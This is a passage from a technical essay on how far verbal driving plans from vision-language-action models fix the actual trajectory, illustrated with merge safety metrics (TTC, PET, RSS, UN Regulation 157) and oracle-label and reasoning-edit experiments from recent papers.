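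Labels of purpose often have no numerical boundary. Jing and colleagues include "yielding" and "merging" in a list of twenty "intents". A vision-language model chooses an intent after watching the video, and a program then rejects choices that contradict the measured motion, such as a right turn for a car that steered left. In one example, the program first proposed "lane change right", and the vision-language model relabeled the same trajectory "avoiding obstacle" because the car was moving away from a construction zone.

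*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) also defines labels by their causes, such as a change of speed that opens a gap for a sideways move, and its instructions tell the annotating model not to treat sideways offset alone as evidence of a manoeuvre. For recordings without language labels, *SteerVLA* (2026) uses a model to judge from camera images and the sequence of speeds and headings whether the car is speeding up, turning or changing lane. The published definitions in schemes like these don't give exact boundaries, so nobody can calculate exactly which trajectories count as "yield, then merge left", or how large that set is.

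### How much the scene, the car and the training narrow the set

One could object that most of these trajectories will never happen. A car on a dry road can't brake much harder than 8 or 9 m/s². A model trained on human driving is unlikely to slow from 15 to 10 m/s and speed up again on an empty road. The trajectory also depends on the camera images, so a model that writes "decelerate" in front of an occupied crossing will probably brake hard enough to stop.

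The objection is largely right about typical behaviour. Wagner and colleagues built a controller that turns each command into a single acceleration, and tuned several of these accelerations to match recorded human driving. Under their rule, "decelerate slightly" at low speed may mean anything between −0.6 and −2.5 m/s², and the best single value was −1.286. For "maintain the current speed", the best value was −0.088, close to the middle of the band. These values don't show how widely drivers vary, but they suggest that the words have a usual meaning well inside their limits. A model's errors are also much smaller than the ranges above. When Zheng and colleagues supplied the correct label, the average error after five seconds was about 2.4 m.

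Jing and colleagues go further and argue that trained models vary too little. They say that models that write out waypoints one after another tend to merge several possible futures into a single averaged path, while models that use flow matching produce a narrow range of paths, mostly those common in the training data. They are arguing for their own alternative, so the claim calls for some caution. If they are right, a model in a given scene will use only a tiny part of S(m).

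A narrow range of trajectories can still be unsafe. Jing and colleagues describe a junction where turning left, going straight and yielding are all reasonable, but the average of the three is a path no car could properly drive. DriveMA's car at the green light is a milder case, since its trajectory was close to its past motion but wrong for the scene. Comfort limits also leave many trajectories open. A car that never brakes or accelerates by more than 1 m/s² can slow to 12.5 m/s or speed up to 17.5 m/s, then return to its original speed. Both count as "keep", but they end 12.5 m apart.

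### Why a guarantee has to cover what the words permit

The objection concerns what a particular model is likely to do, which can be written as a probability distribution p(τ | m, o), the chance of each trajectory τ given the label m and the model's observations o. The set S(m) contains every trajectory the label permits, however unlikely. The two can differ greatly, and p is more useful for estimating how often a car will crash.

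A guarantee that rests on the label, by contrast, has to show that *every* trajectory in S(m) that the car could physically drive is safe in the scene. If even one of them hits the pedestrian, the label doesn't rule out a collision. "Decelerate" fails this test at the crossing because S(m) includes both a trajectory where the car stops in time and one where it arrives at 49 km/h.

Some labels support much stronger conclusions. Under any trajectory that matches DriveMA's "stop", the car will move less than two metres in the next five seconds. A reader who can see that nothing is within two metres of the car or moving towards it can reasonably infer that the car won't hit anything in that time. "Stop" is no more precise than "decelerate" in ordinary English, but it supports a stronger conclusion because the rule behind it limits how far the car can travel.

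It may still be reasonable to trust "decelerate" from a model with a long test record, because that record comes from measuring the model's trajectories. That trust doesn't carry over to another model that writes the same word, or necessarily to the same model after retraining, which can change p without changing any label or threshold. Zheng and colleagues train with a reward for matching the label, which favours trajectories inside S(m) but doesn't distinguish between them. The test record is also likely to be thinnest for unusual scenes, where a model has the fewest examples of what "decelerate" should mean.

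Unlike habits learned in training, physical limits hold whatever the model does, so a guarantee can use them to remove trajectories from S(m). This helps very little at the crossing. The limits remove trajectories in which the car brakes impossibly hard, but in the dangerous ones it brakes too gently or too late, which any car can do.

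## How speed, gap and timing decide whether a merge is safe

At a pedestrian crossing, the danger depends mainly on one car's speed. In a merge, the other vehicles are moving quickly too, so the same move to the left can be comfortable at one moment and impossible a few seconds later. Traffic engineers have standard measures of whether a merge is safe, and these show how much the plan "yield, then merge left" leaves undecided.

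### One merge, three entry times

An ego car, 5 m long, is on a slip road and has slowed to 20 m/s (72 km/h) to let a car in the left lane, the lead car, go by. The lead car and the following car behind it are both doing 30 m/s (108 km/h), with 90 m of clear road between them. The clock starts when the lead car's rear draws level with the ego car's front. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that all three cars hold their speeds and that the ego car moves left instantly.

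The left-lane cars gain 10 m on the ego car every second. After t seconds, there are 10t metres between the ego car's front and the lead car, and 85 − 10t metres between its rear and the following car. The ego car's own length takes up the other 5 m of the 90 m gap. After 8.5 seconds, the following car reaches the ego car's rear, and the ego car can no longer merge into the gap.

Suppose the ego car enters the lane at 2, 6 or 7 seconds. Each time it lets the lead car past and then moves left, so the plan describes all three merges equally well. Four measures tell them apart:

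- The time gap, again the distance over the rear vehicle's speed, is what *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* (2026) calls time headway.
- Time to collision (TTC) is the distance divided by the closing speed, or how long the two have before they touch if neither changes speed or path.
- Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. *HERMES* (2026), which describes a system for predicting traffic conflicts, traces TTC to Hayward in 1972 and PET to Cooper in 1984.
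- Required deceleration is the gentlest steady braking that still avoids a collision. With a gap g, a closing speed Δv and a driver who takes ρ seconds to react, it is Δv² / (2·(g − Δv·ρ)).

For the entry at 6 seconds, the gap behind is 25 m. It shrinks by 10 m while the following driver reacts, leaving 15 m in which to lose 10 m/s. The required deceleration is 100/30, or about 3.3 m/s². The table gives the results for all three entries, with a reaction time of one second.

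| Entry | Gap ahead (m) | Gap behind (m) | Time gap behind (s) | TTC (s) | Required deceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 20 | 65 | 2.2 | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| 6 s | 60 | 25 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 7 s | 70 | 15 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 10 |

The table has no column for post-encroachment time (PET) because here it nearly equals the time gap. If PET is measured at the point where the ego car's rear was when it entered the lane, the following car reaches that point 2.2, 0.8 or 0.5 seconds later.

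The longer the ego car waits before merging, the more dangerous the merge becomes, although "yield" sounds like the cautious part of the plan. After a 2-second wait, the following driver hardly needs to brake. After 6 seconds, the driver has to brake firmly, and after 7 seconds, harder than most tyres allow even on a dry road. In the 7-second case, a following car that braked at 8 m/s² would still hit the ego car's rear with a speed difference of about 4.5 m/s.

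The required deceleration can also be written as Δv / (2·(TTC − ρ)), so it climbs steeply as the TTC approaches the driver's reaction time, ρ, and the denominator approaches zero. If the following driver takes two seconds to react rather than one, the required braking rises only from 0.9 to 1.1 m/s² for the earliest entry, but from 3.3 to 10 m/s² for the entry at 6 seconds.

*Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates* (2025) contrasts an early merging strategy, in which a car takes the first acceptable gap, with a late one, in which it deliberately passes up earlier gaps and merges at the end of the slip road. If the car let another vehicle past, "yield, then merge left" could describe what it did under either strategy.

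### Changing only the ego car's speed

In the next case, the ego car still enters at 6 seconds. It changes speed at a constant rate from time zero until it enters, then holds its speed.

| Acceleration before entry (m/s²) | Speed at entry (m/s) | Gap behind (m) | TTC (s) | Required deceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 17.6 | 17.8 | 1.4 | 14.2 |
| 0 | 20 | 25 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.4 | 22.4 | 32.2 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
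| 1 | 26 | 43 | 10.8 | 0.2 |

Changing the ego car's speed moves it along the gap and changes how fast the following car closes in. These effects reinforce each other, so a change in acceleration of 0.4 m/s² either way, which passengers would barely feel, makes the difference between gentle braking and a collision. Under Zheng and colleagues' rule for DriveMA, the first three rows would all get the speed label "keep".

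The plan also ends too early to determine what happens after the merge. If the ego car enters at 2 seconds and then accelerates at 1 m/s², it reaches 30 m/s ten seconds later. By then the gap behind has shrunk from 65 m to 15 m, and the following driver never has to brake to avoid a collision. If the ego car enters at 6 seconds from a steady 20 m/s, the gap starts at only 25 m, so the car would have to accelerate at more than 2 m/s² for the following driver not to have to brake.

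### The gaps that drivers accept

The length of a gap alone is a poor guide to safety. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) studied cut-ins recorded by Waymo's automated cars. The median gap was 7.58 m in the 706 cut-ins where a human driver moved in front of the Waymo car, and 9.57 m in the 3,172 where one human driver moved in front of another. They suggest that drivers may leave smaller gaps in front of the automated car because they are exploiting its caution or because they trust it to brake smoothly.

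Both medians are well below the 15 m of the latest merge above, but most of these cut-ins were probably uneventful. In 91.4% of the cut-ins in front of the Waymo car, the other driver was going at least as fast as the Waymo car, so the gap wasn't closing and there was no TTC to compute. The Waymo car typically slowed by only 2.4 km/h over the next two seconds. The ego car on the slip road leaves about twice the median gap, but it is 10 m/s slower than the car behind.

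The exact medians may not be reliable. The detector counted only cut-ins within 25 m of the car behind, which leaves out drivers who waited for more room. Alhuraish and colleagues report a median of 12.10 m for the *smallest* distance during the lane change, which is larger than the median at entry. Those figures can't both be right if they describe the same separation. The finding that most drivers cut in at matching or higher speed doesn't depend on these details.

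One replayed cut-in shows how quickly the gap and TTC can change. The human driver entered 7.6 m ahead of the Waymo car, which was closing at 3 m/s, so the TTC was 2.5 seconds. The merge at 6 seconds has the same TTC, but its closing speed is more than three times as high. With a one-second reaction, it needs 3.3 m/s² of braking, compared with about 1 m/s² for this cut-in. The human driver then slowed down, and by the end of the lane change the gap was 5 m and the TTC was 1.1 seconds. The Waymo car braked, and within three seconds the TTC had risen above 3 seconds.

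### How well the measures track crashes

Engineers call TTC, PET and similar metrics surrogate safety measures because they stand in for crash counts. Crashes are rare and random, and *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) points out that identifying a dangerous road by waiting for them is slow.

Some evidence suggests that the substitutes work. *Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones* (2026) cites a simulation study of ten intersections in Shanghai, where conflict counts based on TTC correlated consistently with real crash records. The researchers had to tune the simulated drivers to both traffic flow and safety data before their crash estimates were accurate. The Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) describes a similar comparison for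 83 Canadian intersections. Both studies tested the measures on whole intersections, so a measure that identifies dangerous junctions may still misjudge a single merge.

*Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) raises the related objection that these measures derive risk from assumed motion rather than from calibration against actual collisions. The objection matters little for the entry at 7 seconds, because the cars will collide if the following driver needs a second to react and the ego car doesn't speed up. It matters more at 6 seconds, where the following driver can avoid a crash only by reacting promptly, and someone has to choose a threshold.

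*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) notes that time to collision (TTC) is available during an encounter, whereas observed post-encroachment time (PET) is known only after both vehicles have passed through. A car can therefore use TTC or a predicted PET when deciding whether to enter. Observed PET is more useful for judging afterwards how close the encounter was.

### How much braking a merge may impose on others

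*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep their lane automatically, and in some cases change lane, on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. It says a lane change must not force an approaching vehicle to "unreasonably decelerate", then sets numerical limits. Unless traffic law is more specific, the approaching vehicle must not have to brake harder than 3 m/s² to stay at least as far behind the automated car as that car travels in one second. The calculation assumes that the approaching driver starts braking after 0.4 seconds, or after 1.4 seconds if the automated car hasn't had the whole approaching vehicle in view for long enough.

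At 20 m/s, a car travels 20 m in one second. For the entry at 2 seconds, the following driver would need to brake at about 1.2 m/s², which the rule allows. For the entry at 6 seconds, the gap is already down to 21 m when braking starts, and losing 10 m/s within the last metre would take 50 m/s². The latest entry the rule would allow is at about 4.4 seconds, or 3.4 with the longer delay. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) defines "gap lifetime" as how long a gap should stay above the minimum size for a lane change. Under the UN rule, the ego car's gap has a lifetime of at most 4.4 seconds after the lead car passes.

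The same regulation has a separate test for when another vehicle cuts in front of an automated car. The automated car must avoid a collision if the TTC is more than Δv/12 + 0.35 seconds, provided the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for long enough beforehand. The 12 is twice a braking rate of 6 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds allows for reaction time. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is about 1.2 seconds. The entry at 7 seconds has a TTC of 1.5 seconds, so an automated following car would have to avoid a collision, even though an automated ego car wouldn't be allowed to make that merge. With a reaction time of 0.35 seconds, the required braking is 4.3 m/s² instead of 10 m/s². A reader would need to know whether a human or an automated system is driving the following car, as well as how far away it is, before concluding that the merge must end in a crash.

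The European Union's text of UN Regulation No. 171, on driver-assistance systems, bars a system from proposing a manoeuvre that would knowingly make others "unreasonably decelerate", but the clause sets no numerical limit. Two engineers could therefore accept the rule and still disagree about whether it allows the entry at 6 seconds.

### The RSS safe distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of what it means to drive with reasonable care. The three researchers, all at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, like verbal plans. They observe that a driving instructor tells a learner to overtake the car on the left, not to accelerate at 0.8 m/s² after 13.7 metres, and they have their system plan in similar terms. But they define safety in numbers. For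 two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

d_min = [ v_r·ρ + ½·a_accel·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_accel)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max) ]₊

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The small plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the other values. For the merge, take a response time ρ of 1 second, no acceleration during it (a_accel = 0), braking of at least 6 m/s² by the rear car (b_min) and at most 8 m/s² by the front car (b_max). The rear car is the following car at 30 m/s, and the front car is the ego car at 20 m/s. The terms are then:

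- v_r·ρ, the distance the rear car covers before its driver responds: 30 m
- ½·a_accel·ρ², the extra distance if it speeds up in that time: 0 m
- (v_r + ρ·a_accel)² / (2·b_min), its braking distance from the speed it has then reached: 900/12 = 75 m
- v_f² / (2·b_max), the front car's own braking distance, which it adds to the available space: 400/16 = 25 m

The safe distance is 30 + 0 + 75 − 25 = 80 m. The gap behind the ego car is that large only during the first half second after the lead car passes, so all three entries fail. The gap ahead is safe because, with the ego car as the rear car, the lead car is so much faster that the formula gives a negative safe distance.

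The formula assumes a worst case in which the front car suddenly brakes at b_max, the rear car responds late and brakes only at b_min, and both continue to a standstill. Because the rear car brakes less hard, the distance between them is smallest either at the start or once both have stopped, so it's enough to check those two moments. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a rear car which always responds this way when the distance becomes unsafe never hits the car in front. This guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a later case study in formal verification, has a safety theorem for the same situation.

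### Why RSS is stricter than time to collision

A TTC value can't be classed as safe or unsafe until someone picks a threshold. SUMO is a widely used traffic simulator, and its *SSM Device* records an encounter as a conflict using default thresholds of 3 seconds for TTC, 2 seconds for PET and 3 m/s² for required deceleration. The required deceleration in this table leaves out reaction time. These defaults are for collecting data and aren't necessarily limits for safe driving, but they allow a comparison.

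| Test | Entry at 2 s | Entry at 6 s | Entry at 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUMO: TTC of at least 3 s | pass | fail | fail |
| SUMO: PET of at least 2 s | pass | fail | fail |
| SUMO: required deceleration of at most 3 m/s² | pass | pass | fail |
| United Nations: lane-change rule | pass | fail | fail |
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues: safe distance of 80 m | fail | fail | fail |

The tests give different results for the entry at 6 seconds, and whether it passes the TTC test depends on the threshold. Alhuraish and colleagues cite research in which near-crashes cluster below a TTC of 2 seconds, and by that standard the entry's TTC of 2.5 seconds would pass.

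The disagreement over the entry at 2 seconds is more informative. Its TTC is a comfortable 6.5 seconds, but that assumes the ego car keeps doing 20 m/s. RSS also accounts for the ego car braking. If there is a tyre in the lane and the ego car brakes at 8 m/s² just after entering, it stops after 25 m, which leaves the following car 65 + 25 = 90 m to stop. With a one-second response and braking at 6 m/s², the following car needs 105 m, so it hits the stationary ego car at about 13 m/s (48 km/h). Failing the RSS check means that the following driver's safety depends on the ego car not having to brake hard, but it isn't a prediction that the ego car will have to.

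If the ego car enters 15 m in front of the following car and both are travelling at 30 m/s, there is no closing speed, so TTC gives no warning. The RSS safe distance with the same parameters is still about 49 m. In the table of entry speeds, the ego car that accelerated to 26 m/s had a TTC of 10.8 seconds and a gap of 43 m, but RSS would require 63 m.

Whether an entry passes depends heavily on the parameters. If the following car can also brake at 8 m/s², the required distance falls to about 61 m and the entry at 2 seconds passes. If it may accelerate at 2 m/s² during the response time and can be relied on to brake at only 4 m/s², the required distance is 134 m, more than the space between the two left-lane cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off between caution and traffic flow. A car that allows for infinitely hard braking has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it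 were standing still, and traffic can't flow. They also reject a rule that a merging car must never affect anyone else, because a car following that rule would block the road.

Ordinary drivers often leave a smaller gap than the RSS formula requires. The drivers who cut in front of the Waymo car had a median speed of about 52 km/h and left a median gap of 7.58 m. With the parameters above, two cars both travelling at that speed would need roughly 19 m. RSS may be too demanding as a description of normal driving, or drivers may be accepting a risk that rarely leads to a crash. The cut-in data don't include crash rates, so they can't show which explanation is right.

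Unlike the other measures, RSS determines who must act. It counts a situation as dangerous only if two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the duty to respond depends on which distance became unsafe last. When the ego car moves left at 6 seconds, the following car is already too close lengthwise, so the sideways movement creates the danger and the ego car must stop moving over. If the ego car had entered with more than 80 m behind it, the following driver would have had to brake as the distance shrank. The entry time therefore determines both who is responsible and how hard someone must brake.

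### When the words are enough

Some plans leave just as much of the motion open but still rule out the main danger. Suppose a car is doing 15 m/s, 60 m before a red light, and its plan is "stop at the red light". It could brake steadily at about 1.9 m/s², or hold its speed for two seconds and then brake at 3.75 m/s². The speeds and timing differ a good deal, but in both cases the car stops at the line and never enters the path of the crossing traffic, so there is no PET to compute.

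"Stop at the red light" keeps the car on one side of a boundary and the crossing traffic on the other, so the decision between stopping and crossing matters far more than how the car carries out the stop. If the car drove through the light, it would enter the path of the crossing traffic, and a crash would depend on the timing. The same is true of "merge left", because that plan sends the car into the lane where the danger is.

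Even at the red light, the verbal plan resolves only the conflict with crossing traffic, and only if the car can still stop. At 15 m/s with 10 m left, it would have to brake at more than 11 m/s². How the car stops also matters to the driver behind, since holding speed for two seconds and then braking at 3.75 m/s² gives less warning than braking gently from the start.

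## How far a correct verbal plan fixes the trajectory in experiments

Trajectories that fit a label such as "keep" can end more than 20 metres apart, but a trained model that also receives the road scene as input will produce only some of them. To test how much a correct plan narrows the trajectory in practice, researchers can give the model that plan and measure how far its trajectory still is from the human driver's. Peng et al. and Zheng et al. both ran this test and found that correct labels removed between a third and a half of the error.

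### Replacing the model's label with the correct one

A program applies the labelling rule L to the human driver's recorded trajectory τ* to get the label m* = L(τ*), called the oracle meta-action. The researchers insert m* where the model would normally write its own label. The model then generates a trajectory from m*, the camera images and the car's past motion, and the researchers measure how far this trajectory is from τ*.

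They also run the same scenes with the model's own labels, which gives an error E_own to compare with E_oracle, the error that remains when every label is right. The difference between them is the error caused by choosing wrong labels. Part of E_oracle is within-label deviation, as when the car brakes at the same time as the human did but harder. Another part may come from trajectories that contradict the label, as with DriveMA's car at the green light. Some of E_oracle is unavoidable, since a second human driver in the same scene wouldn't have matched the first one exactly.

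A car on the road cannot have an oracle meta-action, because that label is derived from a trajectory the car has not yet driven. E_oracle measures how well a particular model would do if it always chose the right label from its current vocabulary.

### Timed labels in Counterfactual VLA

Peng and colleagues tested their model and its timed labels over the full 6.4 seconds of the plan. The model sees two seconds of video from two front cameras and 1.6 seconds of the car's past movement. The data cover 80,000 hours of human driving in 25 countries. A program labelled 3,000 of those hours from the recorded motion, and the 73,000 test samples come from those labelled hours. For each sample, the model drew six trajectories without route information.

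| Error (m) | Model's own labels | Correct labels | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE, average of six | 1.62 | 1.00 | 39% |
| ADE, best of six | 0.84 | 0.48 | 43% |
| FDE, average of six | 4.66 | 2.57 | 45% |
| FDE, best of six | 2.36 | 1.24 | 48% |

The model's own labels were already close to the correct ones. Peng and colleagues measured an average intersection over union (IOU) of 0.917 across all time steps and channels, where 1 is a perfect match. Much of that overlap is probably easy to get, since cars spend most of their time going straight in one lane. Correcting the small part that was wrong reduced the average final error by about 2.1 m, so the labels do affect the motion.

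On every measure in the table, more than half of the error persists when the labels are correct. Peng and colleagues conclude that the model already aligns its trajectories well with correct labels and that most of the remaining error comes from wrong labels rather than from turning labels into motion, but their figures don't quite support "most". If much of the 2.57 m is unavoidable, wrong labels may account for most of the error a better model could remove, but the experiment doesn't measure the unavoidable part.

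The remaining error is still much smaller than the labels alone would allow. Accelerations of 0.5 and 2 m/s² both fit the example plan in the model's prompt, but they put the car in positions 23 m apart. The model typically ends up within a few metres of the human driver.

The gap between the average and the best of the six trajectories gives a rough idea of how much the motion varies under one set of labels. All six have the same scene and labels and differ only through random sampling. If they all ended at the same point, the two figures would be equal. With correct labels they are 2.57 m and 1.24 m, so the other five trajectories must end at least 1.6 m from the best one on average.

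Correct labels also didn't help in every scene. Peng and colleagues plotted the best-of-six error with the model's own labels against the error with correct labels. In many scenes, correct labels greatly reduced the error, and those scenes became training examples for the model's self-criticism. In others, the best trajectory was worse with correct labels than with the model's own. Random sampling could explain at least some of these cases, since each error comes from only six draws.

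### One label or a paragraph of reasoning

The first version of the DriveMA paper compares written reasoning with a much shorter plan than timed labels, a single label pair. Zheng and colleagues trained separate models at three sizes to write one of four things before the trajectory: nothing, a label pair, open-ended reasoning, or structured reasoning in fixed stages. They then tested each model on difficult Waymo scenes, both with its own text and with the correct text. The table gives the final displacement error after five seconds.

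| Text before the trajectory | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.02 m | 3.64 m | 3.62 m |
| Own open-ended reasoning | 3.93 m | 3.57 m | 3.52 m |
| Own structured reasoning | 3.88 m | 3.54 m | 3.50 m |
| Own label pair | 3.62 m | 3.49 m | 3.49 m |
| Correct label pair | 2.47 m | 2.38 m | 2.38 m |
| Correct open-ended reasoning | 2.51 m | 2.33 m | 2.29 m |
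| Correct structured reasoning | 2.48 m | 2.30 m | 2.29 m |

For the middle model, the correct label pair lowers the error from 3.64 m to 2.38 m, a reduction of 35%. This is a large reduction given that the lengthwise label carries only about 1.76 bits of information in the training data, less than the answers to two yes-or-no questions. Most of the error remains, though. With correct labels, it is still 2.38 m when the model grows from four to nine billion parameters, so the larger model apparently can't infer from the images what the label leaves out.

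Replacing the correct label with a full page of correct reasoning improves the final position by only 5 to 9 cm in the two larger models and makes it slightly worse in the smallest. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that reasoning has more potential than labels but small models can't use it.

At least part of the result has a simpler explanation, which is that both kinds of text contain the same plan. Zheng and colleagues took the decision at the end of each reasoning text from the same meta-action labels, so the reasoning adds only a description of the scene and the reasons for the plan. The camera images already give the model the scene, so describing it again shouldn't be expected to constrain the motion much more. The comparison doesn't show what longer text would add if it stated a speed, a gap or a time. Zheng and colleagues did try dividing the label into shorter time steps,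 which lowers the error when the labels are correct but makes the labels harder to predict.

The differences of a few centimetres also deserve some caution, because Zheng and colleagues report the best training checkpoint for each type of text, chosen on the same subset of scenes that they used for the scores.

Replacing the model's own labels with correct ones reduces DriveMA's error by 32%. In the NVIDIA study by Peng and colleagues, where the labels also give the timing, the reduction is 45%. This comparison is only rough because the scenes, horizons and models all differ, so the more detailed labels may not be the reason for the larger reduction.

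### What the images and past motion already fix

In both experiments, the models used the images and the past motion as well as the correct label, and an error of about 2.4 to 2.6 m still remained, so the words alone fix the trajectory less precisely than this figure suggests. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues tested a model given only the correct label, which would be necessary to isolate the effect of the words.

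A separate set of experiments suggests that past motion does a great deal of the work. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye*, trained versions of a general vision-language model to drive, each with different information removed. Their data come from nuPlan, a collection of recorded real driving. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for the training examples, with the recorded future trajectory in front of it. The final error after three seconds was:

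- 1.02 m for the version with images, reasoning, and text giving the car's speed, past positions and route
- 1.02 m without the reasoning
- 0.98 m without the reasoning or the images
- 4.60 m with the images and the reasoning but without the text about speed, past positions and route

A model with no view of the road did as well as one that had a view and wrote about it. Over a horizon as short as three seconds, a car's recent motion predicts its path well in most scenes, so the result may be weaker over the five or six seconds that matter in a merge. The collision rate was slightly lower with reasoning (2.15%) than without it (2.55%), a difference of about eleven scenes out of 2,800.

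Song and colleagues also tested what happens when past motion and words conflict. They mirrored the sideways part of the car's history, so that a car that had been drifting left appeared to have been drifting right, without changing the images. The direction of the planned trajectory flipped. In every case they inspected for one of the models, the reasoning directly before the trajectory still gave correct arguments for the original direction, but the trajectory went the other way.

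The opposite test keeps the words the same and changes the images. In *Lost in Fog* (2026), Alpamayo-R1 planned from images with added fog or noise, or with altered lighting. When the model's explanation stayed the same as for the clean image, its trajectory still moved by 4.13 m on average, with a median of 2.16 m. *Lost in Fog* says the trajectory "barely budges", which is fair compared with the larger shifts that came with new explanations. But someone who has only the explanation could not distinguish between these trajectories, even when they were several metres apart.

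### Distance from the recording and danger

An average error of 2.57 m may be harmless on an empty road, but it matters a good deal in the earlier example of a merge at 6 seconds. An unintended acceleration of only 0.125 m/s² over 6.4 seconds produces an error of that size. If the ego car is slower than planned by this amount, the following driver has to brake at 4.8 m/s² instead of 3.3 m/s². If it is faster, the required braking falls to 2.4 m/s², even though the displacement error is the same in both cases.

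Peng and colleagues' table for correct labels doesn't include a collision count, though that would be a better measure of danger. We therefore don't know whether giving the model the right plan reduced collisions, or by how much. It probably helped in some scenes, such as those where the model had planned to keep its speed and the human had braked for a pedestrian. The table also doesn't show how many collisions would remain under a correct plan, which would be more useful than the reduction for judging what the plan is worth.

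The paper's main table gives collision rates for models that write their own labels. A trajectory counts as a collision if it hits the recorded path of another road user within five seconds. Among the models that receive route information, the version without self-criticism collides in 1.96% of trajectories, and the first version with self-criticism in 1.77%. Yet their labels match the correct ones almost equally well (IOU of 0.924 and 0.923), and the average final error is slightly higher with self-criticism (3.95 m) than without it (3.93 m).

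So collisions fell by about a tenth while the labels, on average, got no better. The safer model may have chosen better labels in the few scenes where a collision was likely and slightly worse ones elsewhere, which an average over all scenes would hide. That would mean the words matter for safety and average agreement is a poor way to measure them. Or its labels in those scenes may have been just as good as before, and its trajectories under the same labels safer, in which case comparing labels would miss the improvement. We can't tell which happened from the published averages.

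The models without route information show a similar but smaller mismatch. A second round of training raised label agreement from 0.921 to 0.923 and lowered the average final error from 4.33 m to 4.19 m, while the collision rate rose from 1.91% to 1.94%. The rise in collisions is small enough to be noise, but these results provide no evidence that better labels reduce collisions.

### When the labels get worse

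If correct labels improve the trajectory, wrong ones should make it worse, and a result from Peng and colleagues fits this. By default, the model version they tested adds its optional self-criticism in about 15% of cases. They forced it to skip the criticism every time in one test and to write one every time in another. The first plans were equally good in both tests, with an IOU of 0.913. Forced criticism then led the model to rewrite many plans that had been fine, and the IOU dropped to 0.857. The average final error was 6.37 m, compared with 4.15 m when the model skipped the criticism.

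The model's weights were the same in both tests, so the difference must come from the text it wrote. This is decent evidence that the trajectory follows the labels to some extent. But the forced runs also contain a paragraph of criticism, roughly 170 extra tokens in all, in scenes where the model would normally write none, so they don't test the labels alone. Unfamiliar text could disturb the trajectory even if the labels after it were correct.

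Peng and colleagues say that never criticising the plan underperforms on difficult scenes. In the published averages, this holds for the best of six trajectories, where the final error is 2.22 m without criticism and 2.14 m when the model decides whether to criticise. For the average trajectory, the error is lower without criticism (4.15 m against 4.33 m). The average seems more relevant, since a car can drive only one trajectory.

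### Several instructions for the same scene

Recorded driving makes it hard to tell whether a model uses words. Each scene comes with one trajectory, and the label or instruction describes that trajectory. A model can learn to stop at a red light without reading the word "stop", because the light and the word always appear together. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument and proposes a remedy called Action Dreaming.

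SimLingo is a driving model for the CARLA simulator. For a single moment in a drive, Renz and colleagues simulate several futures for the car, such as speeding up, changing lane or driving towards a traffic cone. The other vehicles keep to their recorded paths, and a simple steering model determines the car's own motion. The researchers pair each future with an instruction that describes it. Because the images are the same for every future, the model can choose the right trajectory only by using the instruction. Some instructions would cause a crash, so the model only predicts the trajectory and never carries them out. A separate setting trains it to refuse unsafe instructions.

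In this training, the instruction supplies information that the images can't. But success in Action Dreaming requires only loose agreement between instruction and motion. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the same dataset and lists the criteria. An instruction to speed up counts as followed if the change in speed exceeds 5% of the current speed. When the instruction names a target speed, the final speed only has to be within 20% of it, so a car told to reach 20 m/s may end anywhere from 16 to 24 m/s. In another category, the trajectory only has to end closer to the instructed end point than to the original driver's end point. A high success rate would therefore show that the model changes its motion in the instructed direction, but not exactly how fast or how far it goes.

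*Language2Drive* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which a model has to carry out two alternative instructions in the same scene, such as passing a vehicle and following it. SimLingo and Alpamayo 1.5 both complete some of these pairs, but no system tested in CARLA completes both alternatives under all three wordings of the instructions. LMDrive, an earlier model that accepts spoken-style commands, has the highest success rate for single instructions among the main CARLA systems, but it never completes a pair under the strict criteria. When it succeeded on a single instruction, it may often have been doing what it would have done without the instruction. *Language2Drive* also reports that the difficulty already appears in the planned trajectories, so errors in steering the car along them aren't the cause.

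An instruction can also describe a change in the scene and leave the model to work out the response. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) ask models, for example, whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red, and then have them plan a trajectory for that case. They compare the plans with 1,000 reference trajectories. Most models either reacted too strongly or planned almost the same path as for the original scene. Across the models, answering such questions correctly had no statistical link to planning well. A model may therefore answer correctly that the car should stop and still plan the wrong amount of braking.

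### Editing the reasoning trace

The most direct test of whether a trajectory depends on the reasoning trace is to change only the trace. Song and colleagues replaced the decision in their model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene and let the model continue from there. Its simulated driving score, out of 100, fell from 92.38 to 92.17. If the car had followed the new decisions, it would presumably have braked on clear roads and driven through red lights, and the score would have dropped much further.

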